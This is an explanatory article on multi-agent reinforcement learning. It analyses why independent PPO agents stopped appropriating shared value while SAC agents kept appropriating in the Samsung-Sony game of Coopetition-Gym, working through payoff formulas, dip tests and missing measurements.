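# Why independent PPO agents can stop exploiting in mixed-motive games, and how off-policy agents compare

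## What are independent learners, mixed-motive games, and on-policy and off-policy training?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of several learning programs, called agents, that act in the same environment. Each agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and shifts toward the actions that brought more reward. Often the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict, which makes the situation a mixed-motive game. For example, firms in a joint venture all want the venture to earn more, but each also wants a larger share. Management scholars call the business version "coopetition".

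What agents learn in a mixed-motive game depends on both the rewards and the learning algorithm. In *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026), agents can put effort into capturing jointly created value for themselves. Under most settings of the game, agents trained with the PPO algorithm ended up capturing nothing, while agents trained with SAC kept capturing value. Explaining this difference requires some game theory and a distinction between two ways of using training data.

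### Taking from a shared pool

Suppose two agents, A and B, run a venture that yields a pool of 12 units. Each either takes from the pool or leaves it alone. An agent that takes gets 4 units and destroys another 2, for example through legal fees. The agents then split the remainder evenly. If only A takes, 6 units remain, so A ends with 7 and B with 3. If both take, nothing remains and each ends with 4.

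| Rewards (A, B) | B leaves | B takes |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| A takes | 7, 3 | 4, 4 |

An agent's *policy* gives the probability that it will choose each available action in each situation. A *best response* is a policy that earns an agent as much as possible, given what the others do. Here, taking is A's best response whatever B does, because A earns 7 rather than 6 if B leaves the pool alone and 4 rather than 3 if B takes. The same is true for B. When both take, they are in a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Together they earn 8 units, but they would earn 12 if both left the pool alone.

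A *Markov game*, also called a stochastic game, adds a state that changes with what the agents do. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines it as a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, a rule for choosing the first state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and everyone's actions. The pool becomes a Markov game if the venture runs for several rounds and spoiled units stay lost, with the size of the pool as the state.

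Agents in a Markov game try to maximise their *return*, the sum of their rewards over time, usually with a discount on later ones. Suppose each round of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, and B always leaves the pool alone. Over two rounds, A gets 7 + 0.9 × 5 = 11.5 if it takes only in the first, and 6 + 0.9 × 6 = 11.4 if it never takes. Over three rounds, taking only in the first gives A 15.55, while never taking gives it 16.26. A table of one-round rewards therefore cannot always show whether taking increases A's return.

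In a repeated game, agents that remember earlier rounds can also punish a taker. That threat can make mutual restraint a Nash equilibrium, even when taking is the best choice in each round considered alone. Albrecht and colleagues explain that the "folk theorems" that establish this require agents to give enough weight to the future.

### When the pool is a social dilemma

A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which what pays each player individually leaves the group worse off. For games with two actions, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use a precise test. Call the reward for mutual restraint R, the reward when both take P, the reward of a lone taker T, and that of its victim S. The game is a social dilemma when:

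- R > P, so mutual restraint beats mutual taking;
- R > S, so mutual restraint beats being the victim;
- 2R > T + S, so mutual restraint beats taking turns as taker and victim;
- T > R ("greed") or P > S ("fear"), so an agent has a reason to take from a restrained partner, or to take in self-defence.

With R = 6, P = 4, T = 7 and S = 3, the pool passes on every count. It has both greed and fear, which makes it a Prisoner's Dilemma. (Where the players' rewards differ, each player's own numbers have to pass; *Fairness over Equality* (2026) sets out the conditions in that form.)

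This result depends on the numbers, though. If a taker captures *g* units and spoils another *w*, taking changes its own reward by (*g* − *w*)/2, whatever the other agent does, and lowers the other agent's reward by (*g* + *w*)/2. If both take, each gets *w* units less than if both had held back. The pool is therefore a social dilemma exactly when *g* > *w* > 0.

| Captured / spoiled per taker | Both leave | One takes (taker, other) | Both take | Social dilemma? |
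|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 0 | 6, 6 | 8, 4 | 6, 6 | No: the agents only fight over a fixed 12 units |
| 4 / 2 | 6, 6 | 7, 3 | 4, 4 | Yes |
| 2 / 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 3 | 2, 2 | No: taking never pays the taker |

The game with 2 captured and 4 spoiled still has mixed motives, because each agent would rather be the lone taker than the victim. But leaving the pool alone is the best response to whatever other agents do, so an agent that learns never to take has learned to play well. In the game with 4 captured and 2 spoiled, an agent that never takes has missed a better option, at least if it plays a single round. We therefore need to know the payoffs to tell whether an agent that takes nothing is playing well.

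Leibo and colleagues point out that cooperativeness in real choices usually comes in degrees, and they sort policies by setting thresholds on some measured behaviour. In their apple-collecting game Gathering, they measure how often an agent fires a beam that temporarily knocks out its rival. The corresponding measure for shared value is *appropriation* (*p*), the share of an agent's effort, from 0 to 1, spent capturing joint value for itself.

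### Learning alone among other learners

*Independent learning* is the simplest way to train several agents. Each agent improves its policy using only its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment instead of modeling them.

But the other agents are learning too. Suppose B takes with probability *q*. Then A earns 6 − 3*q* on average by leaving the pool alone and 7 − 3*q* by taking. Early in training, B might take in 10% of rounds, making A's two actions worth 5.7 and 6.7. Later, B takes in 90% of rounds, and they are worth 3.3 and 4.3. The rules of the game have not changed, but A's environment has become much harsher. This is called *non-stationarity*, which means that the probabilities an agent faces change over time, here because another agent's policy changes.

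Non-stationarity removes the convergence guarantees of single-agent methods. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) point out in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* that an independent learner also cannot always tell chance events from another agent's exploration. If A leaves the pool alone and gets 3, B may have started taking regularly or may have tried taking once, at random. If the venture's earnings are uncertain, A may also have had a bad round.

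Independent learners therefore may not reach the Nash equilibrium, even in a game as simple as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Albrecht and colleagues describe an analysis by Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010) of an idealised independent learner that makes infinitely small updates. In the class of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, this learner's behaviour can change chaotically without settling, and its average reward can exceed the reward for mutual defection, so restraint among independent learners doesn't necessarily mean that something went wrong.

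In practice the method often works well. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues ran PPO independently for each unit in a set of StarCraft II battles, though the units shared network parameters. On a map called "corridor", the team won a median of 80% of test games, while a version whose value estimates used information from all the agents won none. But the agents all received the same team reward, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when one agent's gain is another's loss.

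### One batch of experience, two ways of using it

In the early stage of training, when B takes from the pool in 10% of rounds, A plays a batch of 100 rounds. It leaves the pool alone in 80 of them, earning 5.7 per round on average, and takes from it in the other 20, earning 6.7 on average. On-policy and off-policy algorithms then use this batch differently.

After playing a batch of, say, 100 rounds, an *on-policy* learner raises its probability of taking the actions that earned higher rewards. It then discards the batch and plays another 100 rounds with the changed policy. It discards the old data because the standard formula for directly improving a policy averages over the actions that the current policy would choose, and the old data reflect an older policy's choices.

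An *off-policy* learner can also learn from data that other policies produced, including its own earlier ones. It stores the 100 rounds in a *replay buffer* and trains on random samples from the whole buffer. It can reuse the rounds until newer ones replace them.

In the later stage, B takes in 90% of rounds. A now usually takes too. In its next 100 rounds, A leaves the pool alone 10 times, earning 3.3 on average, and takes 90 times, earning 4.3. An on-policy learner uses only these rounds, so it correctly estimates that taking earns one unit more. The off-policy learner's buffer holds all 200 rounds from both stages. Averaged over the buffer, leaving the pool alone earned 5.43 and taking earned 4.74. Leaving looks better, even though it was worse by exactly one unit at both stages, because most of the records of leaving date from when B took less often.

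Albrecht and colleagues make the same point with a chess player who keeps practising a weak opening because the buffer still holds games from before the opponent learned to counter it. Smaller buffers reduce the problem by discarding old games sooner. The direction of the error depends on how the agents' policies changed together. In the pool example, the stale records favour restraint, but in Pant and Yu's experiment the off-policy agents were the ones that kept taking, so stale data alone does not obviously explain their result.

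Keeping old data also has advantages. A buffer preserves a record of actions the agent has since given up, and it lets the agent train more on each round of play. To keep the comparison fair despite this difference, Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, gave on-policy algorithms ten times as many steps as off-policy ones, for instance 20 million against two million. A comparison at equal numbers of steps may measure the on-policy learner at an earlier stage of its learning.

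*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an on-policy method that collects a batch of data with the current policy, makes several passes over it, and then collects a fresh batch. PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion before the next batch. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) is an off-policy method that uses a replay buffer to estimate the return from each action and shifts its policy toward actions with higher estimated returns. Its objective also rewards the policy for staying random. Independent PPO (IPPO) and independent SAC (ISAC) run a separate PPO or SAC learner for each agent.

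### Entropy and the two meanings of "exploitation"

*Entropy* measures how random a policy is. For a policy that gives each action *a* the probability π(*a*), it is

H = −Σ π(*a*) ln π(*a*).

A policy that takes from the pool half the time and leaves it alone half the time has an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two actions. A policy that takes with probability 0.01 and leaves the pool alone with probability 0.99 has an entropy of 0.06. Over 100 rounds, an agent takes about 50 times under the first policy and about once under the second. Under the second policy, about 37% of 100-round batches (0.99 to the power of 100) contain no taking, and an on-policy learner gets no fresh evidence about taking from those batches.

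When the action is a number such as *p*, the policy is often a bell curve, and a narrow curve centred near zero corresponds to the 99/1 policy. To keep policies from narrowing too early, designers can add an entropy bonus, weighted by an *entropy coefficient*, to the objective that the learner maximises. Schulman and colleagues describe this bonus as optional in PPO and left it out of their simulated-robot experiments.

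In reinforcement learning, "exploitation" usually means choosing the action that currently looks best instead of exploring others, but in the study of social dilemmas it means taking advantage of someone, as when Leibo and colleagues write of "exploiting a cooperator". The two can conflict, because an agent that settles too early on the action that looks best may never discover that it could profit at its partner's expense. From here on, "exploitation" means taking advantage of others, measured by an agent's appropriation *p*.

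## What happened when PPO and SAC agents could appropriate shared value?

In most of Pant and Yu's benchmark, agents choose only how much to cooperate each round. To check whether their findings depended on this restriction, Pant and Yu let agents in one of the twenty games also choose how much of the joint value to capture. They describe the experiment as a preliminary extension, which covers many settings of the game without studying any in depth.

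### The Samsung-Sony game

The game models the joint venture in which Samsung and Sony made liquid-crystal display panels from 2004 to 2011 while competing to sell the televisions that used them. One agent plays Samsung and the other plays Sony. In the benchmark's main study, an episode lasts 40 rounds, each representing a quarter of a year.

In each round, an agent chooses two numbers. Cooperative investment, *c*, is the amount it puts into the venture, up to a fixed endowment. The endowment is 100 units per agent in the documentation of Coopetition-Gym, the paper's software package. Appropriation, *p*, runs from 0 to 1. The agent sets *c* and *p* separately, so it can invest a lot and also take a lot.

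The joint value is the geometric mean of the two investments. If Samsung invests 100 and Sony invests 25, it is √(100 × 25) = 50. If either invests nothing, it is zero. Two parameters determine what appropriation then does:

- η (eta) sets how much an appropriator captures. With a joint value of 50 and η = 0.40, an agent with *p* = 1 captures 20 units.
- β (beta) sets how much appropriation shrinks the common pool. With β = 0.60, the pool shrinks by 30% if one agent sets *p* to 1, and by 60% if both do.

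Each agent's reward also includes a share of its partner's payoff, to represent how much its firm depended on the other. Sony relied heavily on Samsung's factories, so Sony's reward includes 86% of Samsung's payoff, while Samsung's reward includes 64% of Sony's payoff. An agent that reduces its partner's payoff therefore loses part of that amount from its own reward.

The original game, which did not allow appropriation, scored 59 out of 60 on the paper's own checklist for matching the venture's documented history. That score is not evidence that the extended game, which does allow it, is realistic.

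### How much the SAC agents took

Stage A, the main part of the experiment, combined five values of η (0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60) with five values of β (0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90). For each of the 25 combinations, Pant and Yu trained IPPO agents 30 times and ISAC agents 30 times, with a different random seed each time, for a total of 1,500 training runs.

The outcome measure, *p*\*, is the average value of *p* across both firms over the last 10% of training. A *p*\* of 0.42 could therefore mean that both firms took at 0.42, or that one took at 0.84 and the other did not take at all.

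The authors give individual results for only a few combinations:

| Setting | ISAC's *p*\* | IPPO's *p*\* |
|---|---|---|
| η = 0.20, low β | about 0.06 | no figure |
| η = 0.40, β = 0.30 | about 0.42 | no figure |
| η = 0.40, β = 0.90 | higher than at β = 0.75, no figure | no figure |
| η = 0.50, β = 0.30 | no figure | 0 in most runs |

ISAC's agents took more when η was higher, which meant that taking captured more, and less when β was higher, which meant that taking did more damage to the pool. Doubling η from 0.20 to 0.40 raised *p*\* about sevenfold at low β. Pant and Yu describe both trends as consistent for η from 0.20 to 0.40. They don't describe the trends at 0.50 and 0.60, although they report that all the runs are complete.

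This pattern is good evidence that ISAC's agents responded to the payoffs, since agents that had only kept some of their initial random behaviour would not be expected to take seven times as much when η doubled. The smallest values are harder to interpret. SAC's objective rewards randomness and *p* cannot go below zero, so *p* would average above zero even if the best choice were zero. This effect alone might explain a *p*\* of 0.06.

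### Where the PPO agents took nothing

IPPO's agents ended with *p*\* = 0 for most combinations of η and β, except in a narrow band where both parameters were low.

Since *p* is never negative, its average is zero only if every value is zero. PPO chooses its actions partly at random during training, so a *p*\* of exactly 0 means that the agents had stopped appropriating even by accident, unless the figure was rounded or *p* was measured with the randomness switched off.

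It is odd that the band is at low η, where an appropriator captures the least, though its position at low β makes sense because taking does the least damage there. ISAC's agents took more as η rose, while IPPO's agents took something at low η and nothing at high η. If IPPO's agents were missing a profitable action because they rarely tried it, we might expect them to find it most easily where it captured the most. Pant and Yu do not discuss why the band is at low η or report how much IPPO's agents took inside it. The amount may have been no more than the 0.06 that ISAC's agents averaged at η = 0.20.

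The zeros may also hide some variation between runs. In a follow-up at η = 0.50 and β = 0.30, IPPO ended at *p* = 0 "on a majority of seeds" with each entropy coefficient tested, including the default. So a minority of runs may have ended somewhere else. If 20 of 30 runs ended at 0 and the other 10 at 0.4, the average would be 0.13. Either the zeros on the grid describe the typical run and not the average, or the follow-up runs varied more than the originals.

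Any runs that escaped the collapse would show that PPO can learn to appropriate in the same game with the same settings. Comparing their rewards with those of the collapsed runs would also give a first indication of whether the collapse leaves the agents worse off.

### The unexpected rise at β = 0.90

One ISAC result broke the general pattern. At η = 0.40, *p*\* was higher at β = 0.90 than at β = 0.75, even though appropriation does more damage at β = 0.90. The paper discusses two possible explanations. Most runs may have ended near zero while a separate group settled on heavy appropriation, or the runs may have formed a single group that was more spread out than at neighbouring settings.

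To decide between these, Pant and Yu used Hartigan's dip test, which checks whether a set of results has more than one peak. The test uses a curve showing, for each value of *p*\*, the fraction of runs that ended at or below it. The "dip" is the largest vertical gap between this curve and the closest curve for a single-peaked distribution. For the 30 ISAC runs the dip was 0.055, with a p-value of 0.88, so gaps of this size are common in samples from a single-peaked distribution. Six other settings, with at least 22 runs each, gave p-values between 0.147 and 0.993. Pant and Yu therefore withdrew the two-group explanation and called the rise "a high-variance unimodal phenomenon".

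They were right to withdraw it, but the test is only weak evidence that there was a single group. If three of the 30 runs had ended far from the rest, they would have added at most 0.05 to the dip statistic, so the test could easily have missed them. The paper's results from another game also show that a small sample can leave the question unsettled. The returns of three algorithms each seemed to form two clusters over 16 runs, but the test confirmed this for only two of them (p = 0.0036 and p = 0.0050) and not for the third (p = 0.349).

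The dip test also cannot show that *p*\* really rose, because it tests the shape of the results at one setting, and the rise is a difference between the averages at two settings. Pant and Yu do not report either average or a test of the difference.

The paper does not report the same test for IPPO at η = 0.50 and β = 0.30. It would have been useful there because most runs ended at zero and the rest may have formed a second group.

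### Two more algorithms at one setting

In Stage B, Pant and Yu trained two more off-policy algorithms, MADDPG and MASAC, 30 times each at η = 0.40 and β = 0.60. Neither is an independent learner, because each agent's value estimates use information from both agents during training. MASAC is a multi-agent version of SAC, while MADDPG learns a deterministic policy, which always gives the same action in the same situation.

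MADDPG's *p*\* came within two standard deviations of ISAC's. If ISAC's agents took a substantial amount at this setting, the match suggests that off-policy agents can keep appropriating without an objective that rewards randomness. But the paper gives neither ISAC's mean nor its standard deviation, and two standard deviations can be a wide range. If the mean were 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.10, anything from 0.05 to 0.45 would count as a match.

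MASAC's rewards showed the same runaway growth in scale seen in some of the paper's one-dimensional games. In those games, the growth caused some runs to produce undefined values, but that did not happen here. The paper does not report MASAC's *p*\*.

Pant and Yu conclude that Stage B extends Stage A's findings to other algorithm families. This may hold for ISAC's appropriation, but not for IPPO's collapse, since Stage B included no other on-policy algorithm. Their package has several, including MAPPO, a version of PPO whose value estimates use information from all the agents. Sixty runs of MAPPO and an independent on-policy learner at this setting would have provided much better evidence on whether the collapse is specific to IPPO.

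### The authors' claim of an exploration failure

Pant and Yu call IPPO's behaviour a "low-entropy exploration collapse". Because it persisted when they raised the entropy coefficient to 20 times its default, they consider it "a structural behavior of IPPO" in this game and not a hyperparameter artefact. They also draw a broader conclusion, that two-dimensional games like this one "reveal an exploration failure in on-policy methods that uniaxial evaluation does not". ("Uniaxial" games are those where an agent chooses only how much to cooperate.)

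The experiment strongly supports one part of this, that IPPO and ISAC learned to behave differently in the same game under the authors' default settings. Each algorithm had 30 runs at each of 25 settings, so the difference is very unlikely to come from a few random seeds.

The reported evidence does not establish the rest of the claim. The collapse is a failure only if IPPO's agents would have earned more by appropriating, and a failure of exploration only if they missed this option because they tried it too rarely. A claim about on-policy methods in general would require evidence from more than one such method.

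Moreover, one-dimensional games would probably have given some warning. In three of the benchmark's four groups of these games, IPPO earned less on average than an agent that acted at random. Whatever caused this may also have affected IPPO in the two-dimensional game.

### Missing measurements

Four measurements that Pant and Yu do not report would make the collapse much easier to interpret:

- **Cooperative investment, *c*.** If either agent invests nothing, the joint value is zero and there is nothing to capture. An agent with *p* = 0 might be investing heavily and leaving the proceeds alone, or it might be in a venture that has stopped producing anything.
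- **Returns.** These would show whether ISAC's agents earned more than IPPO's. Even that comparison would need some care, because each agent's return also depends on what its partner learned.
- **The entropy of the trained policies.** A high entropy coefficient does not guarantee a random policy. Only measured entropy, preferably over the whole of training, would show when IPPO's agents stopped exploring.
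- **IPPO's *p*\* at each setting, with the number of runs that ended at zero.** This would show how wide the exceptional band is and how much the agents took inside it.

Some of this may be recoverable from the authors' public dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, where they say the runs are in a folder named "tier_1_5_2d_slcd". But the public documentation does not supply the missing details. *Benchmark Results* (Pant and Yu, 2026), the project's results page, lists its benchmark comparisons as "forthcoming". In Coopetition-Gym's *Environment Reference*, the Samsung-Sony game has only one action per agent, and the project's *Scope and Strategic Roadmap* lists games with separate cooperative and competitive actions as planned for later releases.

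Pant and Yu also describe the training settings incompletely. They say they used default settings, matched to their main study, and refer readers to a configuration file in the project's code repository for the details. They report that IPPO's default entropy coefficient is 0.01 and that ISAC adjusts its own automatically. They do not state how long the two-dimensional runs lasted, which matters because on-policy learners often need more steps than off-policy ones.

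Coopetition-Gym's *Evaluation Protocol* includes an IPPO training example with batches of 2,048 steps, ten passes over each batch and a learning rate of 0.0003. At that batch size, PPO would get about 49 batches in the example's default run of 100,000 steps and about 490 in the main study's million-step runs.

However, the example code may not match the experiment. It sets no entropy coefficient, and it creates a single PPO model for an environment that takes both agents' actions together. This would train one learner to control both firms, whereas Pant and Yu describe IPPO as a separate policy for each agent. If the experiment had used this code, its agents would not have been independent.

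It is also unclear exactly how the game rewarded appropriation. In Stage C, the model was adjusted at η = 0.40 and β = 0.60 to fit the venture's history, which was assigned a final appropriation level of 0.3. One of the adjusted quantities was an "appropriation-capture exponent", and its best-fitting value was 5. The printed reward formula has no such exponent, and the paper does not explain whether Stage A used one. If the exponent applies to *p*, an agent with *p* = 0.5 would capture only about 3% as much as an agent with *p* = 1, compared with half as much under the printed formula, so small amounts of appropriation would bring almost no gain.

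## Is zero appropriation a good strategy in this game?

Zero appropriation is usually not a good strategy, according to Pant and Yu's reward formula. In 18 of the 25 settings, including the one where Pant and Yu varied PPO's entropy coefficient, both agents earn most in a single round by appropriating as much as they can. But the formula also fails to predict what the SAC agents did, so the agents may have played a different game from the one printed in the paper.

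### What an agent earns in a round

With two agents, the formula gives agent *i* this reward for one round, where *j* is its partner:

U_i = (e_i − c_i) + f_i(c_i) + α_i g (1 − β p̄) + η p_i g + D_ij π_j

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| e_i − c_i | The part of its endowment that the agent keeps |
| f_i(c_i) | What its investment earns on its own, 20 ln(1 + c_i) in the benchmark's standard games |
| α_i g (1 − β p̄) | Its bargaining share α_i of the joint value g, after appropriation has shrunk the pool. Here p̄ is the average of the two agents' p |
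| η p_i g | What it captures by appropriating |
| D_ij π_j | Its partner's payoff π_j, weighted by how much the agent depends on its partner |

Coopetition-Gym's documentation page for *SLCD-v0*, the original one-dimensional game, gives bargaining shares of 0.55 for Samsung and 0.45 for Sony. The weight D is 0.64 for Samsung and 0.86 for Sony. The paper does not explicitly define π_j for the two-dimensional game, but it presumably means the first four terms of the formula, computed for the partner.

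In the taking game from the introduction, whatever an agent took came out of the pool. Here an appropriator receives η p_i g, and the pool shrinks by a separate amount that depends on β, not η. If η is large and β is small, appropriators gain much more than the pool loses.

### When taking more pays

Suppose Samsung raises its *p* a little while everything else stays the same. For each unit of increase, it captures an extra ηg. The average p̄ rises by only half as much as Samsung's own *p*, so Samsung's share of the pool falls by α_i βg/2 and Sony's falls by α_j βg/2. Samsung counts Sony's loss at the weight D_ij. Adding these up gives the slope of Samsung's reward:

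dU_i/dp_i = g [η − (β/2)(α_i + D_ij α_j)]

This is a special case of Pant and Yu's rule for the whole benchmark: an agent gains by harming its partner whenever its private gain exceeds D times the partner's loss.

Neither agent's *p* appears on the right-hand side. Each agent's reward is therefore linear in its own *p*, and its best choice for the round is either *p* = 0 or *p* = 1, whatever its partner does. For Samsung, α_i + D_ij α_j is 0.55 + 0.64 × 0.45 = 0.838, so taking raises its reward when η is more than 0.419 times β. For Sony, it is 0.45 + 0.86 × 0.55 = 0.923, so taking raises its reward when η is more than about 0.462 times β. Sony's threshold is slightly higher because it depends more on its partner.

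This table shows which agents gain by taking in each setting that the authors tested:

| | β = 0.30 | β = 0.45 | β = 0.60 | β = 0.75 | β = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.20 | both | Samsung only | neither | neither | neither |
| η = 0.30 | both | both | both | neither | neither |
| η = 0.40 | both | both | both | both | Samsung only |
| η = 0.50 | both | both | both | both | both |
| η = 0.60 | both | both | both | both | both |

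Both agents should take everything they can in 18 settings, and neither should take anything in five. Equal bargaining shares would give the same table.

At η = 0.50 and β = 0.30, PPO's agents mostly ended at zero appropriation, regardless of their entropy coefficient. The slopes there are 0.374g for Samsung and 0.362g for Sony, and only two of the 25 settings (η = 0.60 with β = 0.30 or 0.45) reward taking more strongly.

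The slopes would not matter if *g* were zero, which would happen if either agent invested nothing. But the formula gives every agent a reason to invest. Even if its partner invests nothing, an agent earns most by investing 19 units, because each unit up to that point returns more than it costs. If neither agent appropriates, neither can earn more by changing its own investment once Samsung invests about 34 units and Sony about 35. Samsung would then earn about 254 units a round, and switching from *p* = 0 to *p* = 1 would add 13. At η = 0.20 and β = 0.30, switching would add fewer than 3. Zero appropriation therefore misses a modest amount of reward, about 5% in the first setting and 1% in the second.

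Two details of the formula are uncertain. In the original game, the joint value is multiplied by a complementarity factor of 0.65 before the agents share it, but the printed two-dimensional formula omits this factor. If the factor still applies to the shares but not to what appropriators capture, both agents benefit from taking in 23 settings instead of 18. The count is also 23 if π_j means the partner's payoff from the original game, before any appropriation. The printed formula, as interpreted above, is therefore the reading most favourable to PPO's agents.

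### What taking does to the pair

An agent that takes nothing might still be doing something valuable if its restraint made the pair better off. To check this, add up what both agents receive from the joint value, before weighting either one's payoff by D. If both choose the same *p*, the total is

g [1 + (2η − β) p]

Taking therefore raises the total whenever η is more than half of β. This condition holds in 17 of the 18 settings where both agents gain by taking. In the other, where η = 0.30 and β = 0.60, taking does not change the total.

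At η = 0.50 and β = 0.30, with a joint value of 50, the agents receive 50 units between them if neither takes and 85 if both take everything. The extra 35 units come from nowhere in particular. The formula simply pays appropriators more than it removes from the pool, which is hard to square with the idea of a fight over how to divide a fixed amount. Including the weight that each agent puts on its partner's payoff, the joint value contributes these amounts to their rewards:

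| Rewards (Samsung, Sony) | Sony: *p* = 0 | Sony: *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung: *p* = 0 | 41.9, 46.2 | 51.6, 64.2 |
| Samsung: *p* = 1 | 60.6, 60.7 | 70.3, 78.8 |

Both agents earn far more reward when both take than when neither does. Samsung's reward is higher even when only Sony takes than when neither does. Samsung's own payoff falls by about 4 units, but Sony's rises by almost 22, and 64% of that increase counts toward Samsung's reward.

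Appropriation would also encourage investment. When both agents take everything, each receives more from any increase in the joint value, so equilibrium investments rise to about 74 units for Samsung and 81 for Sony. In this setting, agents that hold back from appropriating miss out on both a larger venture and a larger payment from it.

With these shares and weights, a single round is a social dilemma only when η/β is between about 0.462 and 0.496. None of the 25 settings falls in that range. The closest ratios are 0.444, where only Samsung gains by taking, and 0.5, where Sony is slightly better off if both take.

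The weights on the partner's payoff explain much of this. If each agent received only its own payoff, a single round would be a social dilemma in five settings: β = 0.45 and 0.60 with η = 0.20, β = 0.75 and 0.90 with η = 0.30, and β = 0.90 with η = 0.40. In each of these settings, the weights make restraint the best choice for at least one agent. The benchmark has a "private" reward option that removes the weights, so Pant and Yu could use it to rerun the five settings as social dilemmas.

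Repeated play does not make restraint a better strategy in the 17 settings where both agents earn more when both take. Threatening to punish an agent for taking is useful only if both earn more when both hold back. If the printed formula includes everything that affects the agents' rewards, the PPO agents gave up reward and got nothing in return.

### Why the SAC agents do not fit either

According to the formula, both agents should end at *p* = 1 when η is 0.40 and β is 0.30, but ISAC's agents averaged about 0.42. At η = 0.20 and low β they averaged about 0.06, although full appropriation would still be worthwhile for both agents at β = 0.30. ISAC's agents took more than IPPO's, but they too were far from the best choice the formula implies.

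Both reported averages are below 0.5, the average for a completely random agent, and SAC's preference for randomness cannot account for this by itself. If reward rises with *p* and the agent also earns a bonus for staying random, its ideal policy still favours high values, so its average should be above 0.5. Short training is not a good explanation either. SAC's policies usually start near the middle of the action range, so an agent that had learned only part of the way toward 1 should also average above 0.5. Either the learning process pushed these agents' averages down, or the game punished appropriation in a way that the printed formula leaves out.

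The formula does better at explaining ISAC's unexpected rise at β = 0.90, which happened at η = 0.40. The slopes there are close to zero (0.023g for Samsung and −0.015g for Sony). When taking hardly affects the reward, we would expect the final values of *p* to vary widely between runs, and the bonus for randomness to pull their average toward the middle. Pant and Yu did find high variance at this setting.

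Trust is the most obvious candidate for a missing penalty. The original Samsung-Sony game tracks how much each firm trusts the other. In the version that Coopetition-Gym documents, trust starts at 0.65 and falls when a firm invests less than its baseline of 30 units. The game ends early if average trust drops below 0.05. Trust also falls faster than it grows. Coopetition-Gym's *Theoretical Foundations* gives the rule for a violation:

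loss of trust = λ⁻ · |s| · T · (1 + ξ D_ij)

Here T is current trust, *s* is the size of the violation, capped at 1, λ⁻ is 0.28 in this game, and ξ is 0.45. Each round of full violation reduces Samsung's remaining trust in Sony by 36% and Sony's remaining trust in Samsung by 39%. If both firms kept this up, the game would end after six rounds.

The documented rule applies only to investment. But if the two-dimensional game also treated appropriation as a violation, taking everything would give up most of a 40-round episode for a gain of about 5% a round. Taking a little might do less damage, so the best *p* could be zero or somewhere between zero and full appropriation.

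A loss of trust might instead reduce the joint value gradually without ending the game. At η = 0.50 and β = 0.30, the joint value would have to fall by about 40% before the agents earned less from it through mutual taking than through mutual restraint.

The extended game may link trust to appropriation, but the evidence is indirect. In Stage C, Pant and Yu adjusted the game, including its "trust restoration rate", to reproduce a history in which trust holds at 0.85, falls to 0.3 and ends at zero, with appropriation ending at 0.3. The paper does not explain how appropriation affects trust, so the link is a guess.

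### How a capture exponent could turn zero into a trap

The other quantity Pant and Yu adjusted in Stage C was the "appropriation-capture exponent", ξ, which had a best-fitting value of 5.00. Such an exponent would most naturally apply to *p* in the capture term, which would become η p_i^ξ g. The paper's formula would then be the special case ξ = 1.

An exponent above 1 changes the payoffs near zero. An agent that takes a little captures almost nothing, but it still shrinks the pool in proportion to *p*. At η = 0.50 and β = 0.30, Samsung's change in reward from raising *p* above zero would be

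g (0.5 p^ξ − 0.126 p)

With ξ = 5, the gain is negative for small *p* and falls to its lowest value, −0.048g, at about *p* = 0.47. It becomes positive only above *p* = 0.71. At *p* = 1 the gain is 0.374g, the same as without the exponent, because 1 raised to any power is 1. Zero is then a local optimum, meaning that any small change from it makes the agent worse off, although a large change would make it better off.

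| Exponent ξ | Samsung gains if *p* is above | Sony gains if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

So an agent at zero that tried only small amounts of appropriation would correctly learn that they don't increase its reward. But it would still miss a better option in the same 18 settings as before, because the exponent doesn't affect the comparison between *p* = 0 and *p* = 1.

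An exponent of 5 would also help explain why ISAC's agents apparently found profitable appropriation less often when η was lower. At β = 0.30, Samsung would gain only by taking more than 0.75 when η is 0.40, and more than 0.89 when η is 0.20.

An exponent above 1 would not explain moderate appropriation as a best choice, because either 0 or 1 would still be optimal. We would expect appropriation to end near 1 in successful runs and near 0 in the others. The paper's dip tests found no such groups, although they could have missed a small one.

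An exponent below 1 could make a moderate *p* optimal. But if both reported ISAC averages, 0.06 and 0.42, were the best choices at β = 0.30, fitting them would take both an exponent of about 0.64 and damage to the pool about 2.7 times as large as the formula gives. Two averages are too few to estimate two unknowns with any confidence, but the fit also suggests that the agents faced a penalty for appropriation that the paper does not report.

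It is unclear which exponent Stage A used. Pant and Yu describe Stage C as an existence proof, showing that some settings of the game can reach the historical targets, "without establishing that the default-parameter regime is itself aligned with the historical case". This suggests that the default exponent was not 5, and Stage A may well have used the default. The fit is also a weak reason to prefer 5. The best-fitting trust rate, 0.100, was at the lower edge of the range they searched, so a better fit may lie outside it. They also fitted the trust rate and the exponent only at η = 0.40 and β = 0.60, where an exponent of 5 would make the historical appropriation level of 0.3 a losing choice for both firms.

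The project's documentation does not explain the value of 5.00. In Coopetition-Gym's notation, ξ is the factor in the trust rule above that makes violations more damaging when one firm depends heavily on the other. That factor ranges from 0 to 1, and Coopetition-Gym's *Parameter Reference* recommends 0.50, so 5.00 must refer to a different quantity. Finding out how PPO's agents were rewarded for taking a little would require checking the reward function in the code that ran Stage A.

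### Testing fixed levels of appropriation

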